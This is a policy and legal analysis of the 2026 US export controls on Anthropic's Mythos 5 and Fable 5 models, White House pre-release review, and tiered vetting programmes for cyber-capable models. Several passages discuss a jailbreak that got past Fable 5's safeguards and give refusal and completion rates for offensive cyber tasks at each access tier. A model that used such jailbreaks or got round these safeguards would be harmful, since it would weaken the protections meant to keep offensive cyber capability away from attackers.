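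Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day, and on 26 June Lutnick wrote again, to the company's chief compute officer, according to Fortune (2026). Under the letter's main provision, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A", to those entities' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Supplying the model to anyone else still required approval, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

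Reports give different dates for the return of Mythos 5, mainly because the government approved access before Anthropic restored it. The government approved the listed organisations on 26 June. The next day Anthropic told Axios that it was still setting up their access, and by 30 June it had restored the model to "a set of US organizations". On 1 July it announced that access to both models was back, but did not specify which Mythos partners had access.

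Foreign partners probably waited longer. On 30 June, after the licence requirement had ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for its other American and international partners. The European Commission first confirmed in September that ENISA had the model.

Accounts of who was on the list differ too. DW describes a small group of American cybersecurity firms. Reddie (2026) and the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* both mention major American firms and government agencies. Anthropic, quoted by Mondaq, described US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". A list of utilities, security firms and public agencies would fit most of these descriptions, so DW's is probably too narrow.

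On 30 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day, and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds a little later. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the removal as an exchange for security commitments. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. As a result, Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

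Anthropic also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this opinion. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why the Commerce Department needed an emergency order.

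### The first legal ground: emerging technology

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in its analysis of the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security.

The section, in Title 50 of the US Code (War and National Defense), requires the Commerce Secretary to control the export of such technologies. He may do so through interim measures, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly had letters to single companies in mind. The section names no countries, but the Secretary must at least require licences for exports to countries under a US arms embargo. He could also require licences worldwide for any technology the section covers.

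However, the section covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Under that subsection, several agencies decide together which technologies qualify. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would hold back American developers, and whether controls would work. The process must also include public notice and comment. There is no public sign that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had gone through this process, and the models were three days old at the time.

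Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked about this on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. Their question was a good one, although they cited (b)(2)(B) for the notice requirement, which is in (a)(2)(C). Paragraph (b)(2)(B) is also awkward for the government because it requires the Secretary to consider restricted-country lists and likely users when he sets the level of control, and Lutnick set the same level for Canada as for China.

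Interim controls seem meant for the gap between identifying a technology and writing a full regulation for it. The government could reply that an interim control would be useless if it had to wait for a long process to finish. That makes sense as policy, but it does not fit the wording. The government would have a much stronger case if it could show that the agencies had already identified advanced AI models as a class.

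Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He was comparing is-informed letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. He may be right, but his testimony does not establish whether the technology had gone through the process in subsection (a).

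Two smaller provisions are also relevant to Fable 5. The Secretary may not use this section to control anything protected by section 1702(b) of the same title, which covers personal communications and "informational materials" such as books and films. It is an open question whether a chatbot's answers belong in that category. The Secretary also does not have to require licences for finished products that a company generally makes available to its customers. Fable 5 fits that description well, but this provision does not stop him from requiring a licence for it.

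### The second legal ground: foreign military intelligence

Section 744.22(b) of the EAR applies to any item subject to the regulations, so it could apply to the models even if no entry on the control list covered them. BIS can use it without notice or comment.

BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows the agency to require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, the military-intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria. Military intelligence here means the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces, such as Russia's GRU.

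To extend the restriction from ten countries to the whole world, the government has to rely on the risk of diversion. A GRU officer can use an account opened in Germany as easily as one opened in Moscow, and the developer may be unable to tell who is using it. The regulation covers these services "wherever located", so BIS could reasonably use it against a suspicious reseller in a third country, for example.

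The rule is much harder to apply to every foreigner, because an order that covers all exports of a product does not concern "specific exports" in any ordinary sense. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the military-intelligence concern a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Nationality is also a poor way to identify spies. Any nationality check Anthropic had would have blocked a Canadian nurse in Ohio but not a GRU officer using a stolen American account.

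BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement was close to a ban. If BIS had followed that policy, it would probably have refused a German bank that applied for Fable 5, even though nobody suspected the bank of anything.

A further weakness of both legal grounds is that they cover only exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS's three cloud opinions treat remote use of hosted software as none of these. Yet according to the Mayer Brown analysis in Mondaq, the letter treated access through an API (the connection by which a customer's programs send requests to a model) as a controlled release. The lawyers add that the letter treats the models as technology without naming any item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use.

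If the cloud opinions are right, Anthropic arguably needed a licence only to send the weights abroad or show controlled technology to foreign staff, and could have let foreign users keep querying the models. No sensible company would have tested that theory with 90 minutes to decide and a letter that mentioned criminal penalties. The order had a stronger legal basis as applied to any foreign engineers at Anthropic who could open the weight files, provided that weights count as technology.

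### The case for acting at once

The best argument for the order comes largely from Anthropic's own statements. The company says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model. Anthropic also thinks that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible and that someone will likely find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official who believed this would have seen a very dangerous model on sale to the public behind filters that a major technology company reported its researchers had got past.

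Waiting was also risky. A notice-and-comment process usually takes months, and if a foreign intelligence service had used the model to find serious flaws in that time, no later order could have undone it. According to Axios, the administration also claims that Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. Kessler denied that the department had simply reacted to a complaint. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, and pointed to CAISI as the office that assesses such risks.

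This is a decent argument for a broad order on the first evening. It is less persuasive as an argument for keeping the order that broad for the 14 days officials took to exempt anybody, because in that time they could have read the Amazon report, tested the model, and exempted American users or allied governments.

The order may also have denied foreign users very little capability. If Anthropic's tests are right, a foreign spy could have got the same help from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which both stayed available. Security professionals backed Anthropic in an open letter dated 14 June. Reuters reported more than 80 signatories, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120. The signatories know the subject well, but they probably also use these models at work.

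The government did not publish its evidence, which made all of this hard to check. It also published no standard, so other developers could not tell what sort of finding would bring them a similar letter. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new model releases. That is probably too strong, because the government could have limited the standard to models with Mythos-level ability, but nobody could be sure without a published standard.

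On 3 August five senators sent six senior officials a letter, published by Sen. Gillibrand's office (2026), asking how the administration would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability, which laws it would rely on, and how a company could appeal. They also warned that customers would turn to Chinese models, and mentioned that a Chinese AI lab's share price had roughly doubled after the order. The worry is reasonable, but one share price is weak evidence for it.

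Anthropic has started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score close to zero for what it adds to existing tools. The scale would be more useful if someone other than the model's developer did the scoring.

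Commerce also had a more open legal route. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest the 0Y521 series, a temporary category on the Commerce Control List for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. BIS could have used the series to publish technical thresholds that applied to every developer.

### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the government because it had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing business with it.

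Two courts have since reached opposite results on the designation, under different laws. In late August a federal judge in California ruled that the measures were "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's supporting record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation made under a separate procurement law, with one judge dissenting. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, and the request was pending in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

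Neither ruling concerned the June order, which came from a different department, but the history still makes people suspicious of it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, written before the letter's text was known, noted speculation that the government was targeting the company and said it was unclear why Commerce had chosen only Anthropic's models.

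One innocent explanation is that the Amazon report was about Fable 5 and not a rival's model. The government also put pressure on OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. But that request came before the release, and the government treated Anthropic more harshly by issuing an order with criminal penalties three days after Anthropic's release. Whether it did so out of revenge is unproven. The best evidence would be tests of rival models against the same standard, which the four House members asked Commerce to provide.

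### The lawsuit and the licences that remain

Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated, but one of its customers sued. Legion LegalTech, which makes software for lawyers, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. Sources disagree on whether the company is American (The Next Web, 2026) or Canadian (Mealey's, *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic’s Top-Line AI Restored*, 2026). It has employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable 5. It asked the court to cancel the order and to restore its access while the case continued. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

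A week later the government lifted the controls, which gave Legion what it wanted. No ruling or dismissal has been reported since. The government's obvious defence is that the case is moot because there is no longer a live dispute for the court to decide. Legion could reply that Commerce might impose similar controls again. That reply has some force, since Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Unless the court accepts it, no judge may ever decide whether the order was legal.

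None of the licence requirements in the June letters appears to remain in force. Anthropic, Fortune (2026) and Spencer Fane all describe the controls as lifted, relaxed or withdrawn, and Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. S&P Global wrote in mid-July that the agency had "partially reversed" the restriction, but that description fits the letter of 26 June better than the letter of 30 June. The ordinary export rules still apply to both models, including the embargoes and the general ban in section 744.22(a) on knowingly exporting anything to the listed military-intelligence services.

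## US government review before release and approval of foreign users

Since Commerce withdrew its June letters, no published US rule has applied specifically to cyber-capable models, but the US government still influences which foreign users get them. Officials test models before release, comment on developers' lists of early customers, and can threaten an export order. The main public document is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before the first letter to Anthropic.

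### The executive order of 2 June

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* applies to "covered frontier models", a class that depends entirely on cyber ability. The order contains no threshold. It leaves that to a classified benchmarking process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, had 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer could:

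- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to select the partners that get early access.

Under the order, the 30 days come before even the early partners get the model, although press reports often describe them as a wait before public release. An organisation outside that group would also have to wait for the partners' period to end, and the order does not limit how long that period can last.

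According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft gave the government 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The draft also left the Commerce Secretary out of the consultations.

The order doesn't mention foreign users or allied governments. It directs CISA to help American agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Early access is meant to protect "critical infrastructure", but the order doesn't specify which country's. Officials could approve a German grid operator under this wording, but nothing requires them to consider one.

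Some government testing was already under way. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the three companies agreed in May to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, access to unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic made similar agreements in 2024 and later renegotiated them. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May, although Congress has never given it a permanent legal basis. The order does not name CAISI and gives its parent institute only a consulting role.

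### The unpublished framework

A White House official told CBS News that the government had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House also refused to say who had seen the framework or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

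The White House's framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was asking for its release. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mainly large companies had read it and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

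The order requires the benchmarks to be kept secret, but not the rest of the framework. A bank in Milan cannot find out whether there is a procedure for foreign partners, or whether its ownership or its staff's nationality would count against it.

### The staged launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through government review in June, before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites an unnamed source as saying that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first such request to an American company before a launch. On 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government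 had tested and approved it.

The source attributed the intervention to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's assessment was more modest. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

OpenAI confirmed the government's request on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a preview for a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, puts the number of partners at 20.

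Accounts differ on the government's part in choosing the partners. OpenAI's published wording could mean that it only told officials who they were. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described a process in which it shared names and the government gave feedback. Altman, however, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is probably the best guide to how the process felt inside OpenAI. These accounts are compatible if OpenAI dropped any name that officials objected to, but it is not known whether they objected to any.

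CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. It was also "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The restricted stage lasted 13 days, and most foreign customers seem to have had access only for the last two. OpenAI had complained at the start that such a process keeps the best tools from "global partners" and others, and should not become the "long-term default".

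Axios' source called the outcome a "green light". A White House official objected to the term: "No such permission is required or granted."

### Reported decisions on foreign recipients of Mythos

Most of the evidence that the White House restricted access to Mythos before June comes from unnamed sources. In late April the Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the roughly 50 that already had the model. The version in Hindustan Times, *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model*, cites people familiar with the matter who said that officials opposed the plan on security grounds. One of them said some officials also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without slowing the government's own use.

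An anonymous administration official separately confirmed the opposition to Bloomberg (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026, *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*). The opposition is therefore fairly well established, but the worry about computing power rests on one person's account. Officially, the White House said only that it was balancing innovation and security. Neither article gives the number of foreign organisations among the 70, so the episode is weak evidence of a policy specifically against foreign governments.

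The evidence about the EU is weaker. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*, from a trade site, claims that the European Commission had to seek US permission to get access. This would be important if true, but it needs better confirmation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic had agreed to admit ENISA around the end of May. If the White House had been blocking the EU, it had either stopped by then or failed to prevent Anthropic from making the offer.

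According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the recipient was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had withdrawn its access without any such threat.

The June controls made no exception for allies. The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web (2026) reported. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that after the controls ended, Anthropic and the administration went ahead with plans to give Mythos to 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Officials had opposed an expansion less than half that size in April, so their objection did not set a permanent limit. Axios also noted that Commerce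 kept the power to withdraw access when it saw fit.

### The September accord and the October task force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

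On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies among those the group will consult, but does not list foreign governments.

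Neither the accord nor the task force has changed anything for foreign users so far. The accord concerns how companies control their models, and its published commitments do not cover who may receive them. When officials met the signatories on 3 December, they set dates for the auditors (31 December) and the first board reviews (31 January). The White House's account of the meeting, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), includes nothing on foreign access. Foreign customers may benefit indirectly if the audits make the models safer. The task force could still address foreign access in its report.

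### Whether the review is voluntary

A company may decline a review without breaking any rule. Section 3(c) of the June order provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model. However, it does not forbid officials to use powers they have from elsewhere, and section 5(a) expressly preserves existing agency powers, such as Commerce's power to send is-informed letters. Section 5(c) prevents anyone from using the order to enforce a right in court. Commerce could therefore still try to impose a licence requirement on the model of a company that declined a review.

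David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", that chief executive Dario Amodei had refused, and that the government had then "reluctantly" imposed the export restrictions. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* includes his statement. A source close to Anthropic denied to Axios that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

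Sacks described a request about a model already on sale, so his account does not show the government punishing a company for skipping a review. However, other officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. The order requires nothing of companies, but this complaint suggests that some officials did not regard it as optional.

Commerce sent its letter even though Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model, as Mondaq notes. Anthropic says it had also received explicit approval to release Fable 5.

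Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* predicts that participation will be "closer to de facto mandatory". That is probably right for any developer with many foreign customers, since an export order can cut those customers off. It is harder to show that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 because it feared such an order. OpenAI did so two weeks after Anthropic lost both its models, and objected publicly at the time. But according to Axios' source, it had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's trouble began.

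### Arguments for and against informal review

The main advantage of informal review is speed. GPT-5.6 went from a restricted preview to a public launch in less than two weeks. A formal threshold written for April's models might have been useless by September. An informal request can also be milder than a formal licence requirement like the one Anthropic faced, which carried a presumption of denial. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised the order's "voluntary and phased approach" in TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

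Officials may also have classified evidence that a developer lacks. A developer can search company registers, but it cannot normally read intelligence reports about who really controls a customer. If the White House was right about the telecom company, the case is a good example, because Anthropic had approved a customer whose connections worried the government.

Critics object that the system gives officials the power of a licensing authority without the usual limits. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who argued that it has "no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". They also report a worry that the government could favour some companies over others, because it has published no criteria and companies that lose out cannot appeal.

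Foreign applicants are in a worse position than the companies. The developer and the US government discuss the list privately, so a European bank that is missing from it may never learn which of them left it off, and would not know whom to persuade or what to correct. Allied governments have no formal role in the process. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone would need in a shared crisis. The argument is strong for Britain, because AISI's tests are among the best public evidence on what these models can do.

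The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access. Part of its argument is that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have bargaining power, because they supply essential parts of the chip industry and American controls will not work well without them. The group would give allies a place to object, although Commerce could still overrule them.

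Secrecy is justified for the benchmarks and the intelligence on particular customers, but not for who decides, how long a decision takes, or how a rejected organisation can ask for reconsideration. In ordinary export licensing, BIS already publishes its rules and review policies, and officials can still use classified information when they decide a case.

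## How AI companies choose who may use their cyber models

A bank or power company that wants a cyber-capable model normally applies to the model's developer through a web form. Anthropic and OpenAI both run trusted-access programmes, in which they check who the applicant is and what security work it does. They let approved applicants use models that refuse fewer requests and provide cyber functions withheld from the public.

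Companies now restrict access less by model than by the model's settings. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are still the same model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI offers reduced cyber refusals in GPT-6 Astra only to customers in its strictest tier.

### Safety thresholds and the decision to restrict

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on dangerous capabilities that sets two levels for cyber capability, "High" and "Critical". A model is High if it can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy cyber intrusions at companies or industrial sites. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* reported that definition in December 2025. It also reported that OpenAI planned to treat each new model as if it would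 reach High and to set up trusted access for known users. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High, which it did as a precaution. OpenAI warned in August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical, and formally rated it Critical on 1 September.

These levels are a poor guide to who can use a model. Astra is rated Critical but is on public sale. GPT-5.6-Cyber is rated only High, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), but OpenAI supplies it only to vetted customers. Astra's public version has its safeguards switched on, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly to comply with requests that its other models refuse. GPT-6 Cyber, released in November, is rated Critical and was built to find and exploit flaws. OpenAI gave it first to selected customers in the strictest tier, according to NDTV's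 *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no comparable cyber threshold, so Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April based on a judgement about that model alone. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the company first needed safeguards to block the model's most dangerous output.

On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) still said that, as far as the company knew, no developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It may have decided that its new classifiers were good enough, but it had not published a threshold that others could use to check that decision.

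### Where the first Mythos partners were

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside launch partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

In June, Anthropic expanded access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

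Anthropic did not publish a list of countries, but the Financial Times obtained one from people familiar with the matter. Goel's *India gets access to Anthropic's powerful AI cyber security model Mythos* gives the list as India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland and seven EU members (France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden). The organisations included Samsung, the payment network Swift, the securities depository Euroclear, NATO and ENISA.

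That list includes no country in Africa, Latin America, the Middle East or South-East Asia, and no eastern member of the EU. It appears to be missing at least one country, because Anthropic gave the total as "more than 15" and the list has only 14, or 15 with the United States, whose companies also joined in June.

A test based on the number of people affected favours large suppliers in large markets. Estonia has about 1.4 million people, so even the worst attack on its power grid could not affect close to 100 million. Anthropic could reply that fixing widely used software protects everyone who uses it, which is true of Swift, whose network connects banks worldwide. A bank in Nairobi benefits when Swift repairs a flaw, but it still cannot use Mythos to examine its own systems.

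Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. By August it was using Mythos 5 in Claude Security, its code-scanning product for business customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense*. Businesses could therefore benefit from the model's findings without direct access to the model.

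### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only its less restricted models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real | Identity or business registration; description of the work; account security |
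| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Evidence of past testing work; background checks on staff; controlled devices |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Case-by-case review with the US government; proof of authority to test |
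| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and individuals | Fewer refusals on some general models | Identity; purpose; for individuals, a hardware security key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models; fewer refusals on Astra | Separate approval; stronger verification and access controls |

An individual who applies to Anthropic for access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number. In April only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos. Independent researchers can now apply for it and expect an answer in about two days, although the Defense tier's safeguards remain in place.

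Red Team Access requires evidence that the applicant tests systems for a living. A security firm can offer a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw, or an accreditation such as Britain's CHECK or America's FedRAMP. Anthropic gives these accreditations only as examples and names no French or German government scheme, so a French firm could presumably submit a French one. A smaller firm without such credentials can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has two certified testers, and can show public information about its services and a sample of recent work.

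Anthropic verifies the employer and mostly relies on the employer to vet its own staff. For Red Team Access, the organisation attests that it runs background checks, and its administrator can later add other members of the approved team without a new application. The published requirements do not include the users' nationalities. If the Commerce Department repeated its June order, Anthropic probably still could not tell which of a bank's staff were foreign nationals.

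The access tier greatly affects what a model will do. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5, a publicly available model, on ten multistage attack challenges, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards intervened in 46 attempts and the model completed four. Under Red Team Access, the safeguards never intervened and the model completed 34.

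That last result is a success rate of 68%, almost the same as the 67.6% Anthropic reports for Opus 5.5 on the same benchmark without safeguards. For this kind of attack, a Red Team customer seems to get the model's full ability, so preventing misuse depends on the employer's checks, Anthropic's monitoring and the contract. Anthropic still blocks the most destructive actions in this tier, such as deploying ransomware.

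### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI vets users through a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which governs Daybreak, the company's wider range of security products. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* described a general model with adjusted safeguards for most defenders and a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for a smaller group. In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into Blue and Red tiers.

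OpenAI uses filters to screen requests to its models and trains the models to refuse some requests that get past the filters. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Red offered GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less.

Removing the filters alone barely changed how often the model answered offensive requests. OpenAI tested requests for things like exploit chains and ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with the filters and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0%. In one published example, a user asked for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts the cookies stored by Chrome. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A thief could use such a program as easily as a tester could, so preventing misuse depends heavily on OpenAI's decision about who the user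 is.

OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue customers on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red customers get reduced refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and they can connect their own software to it only from internet addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI decides who gets access based on identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last factor probably favours a well-known security firm over a small hospital. OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months may partly offset this advantage, since OpenAI lists critical-infrastructure operators and state and local governments among the intended recipients.

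Individuals must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. They go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is the one logging in, which makes the account harder to steal. Individuals cannot currently apply for Red.

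Governments apply to OpenAI's programme through a separate route. Approved agencies may use it only for defensive work, and OpenAI's terms exclude offensive operations. Government contractors may use it only for the approved government work.

Google also restricted Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental model for security analysis, which it offered in April 2025 to selected organisations, professionals and non-profit groups for research. The company resells Claude through its cloud service, but customers there who want fewer blocks on cyber requests still need Anthropic's approval.

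### Country and ownership rules

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a list of countries where they offer their services. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are on neither list. The lists are company rules, so they apply even where the law requires no export licence. dev.ua reports that Anthropic can also block accounts created from unsupported places.

Companies can easily evade a location test by using a foreign subsidiary, so Anthropic added an ownership test in September 2025. It bars organisations that are subject to control from a country where Anthropic does not offer its services, wherever they operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such countries. The test therefore excludes a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company, but not a Chinese citizen working in Munich for a German carmaker.

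The wider test of control is unclear, unlike the 50% figure. A European company with a 49% Chinese shareholder would be under the limit but could still fail if that shareholder effectively ran it. Anthropic would need to see shareholder agreements to find out, and company registers often do not contain them.

Anthropic once published broader grounds for refusing applicants to its cyber programme. The October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* listed the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel access to it. Anthropic could therefore refuse even an entirely privately owned company if the law of its country let the state demand the company's help. Anthropic also said it would be more cautious towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

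A later version of the page leaves these reasons out. Anthropic may still apply them, but an applicant who reads only the current page would not know about them.

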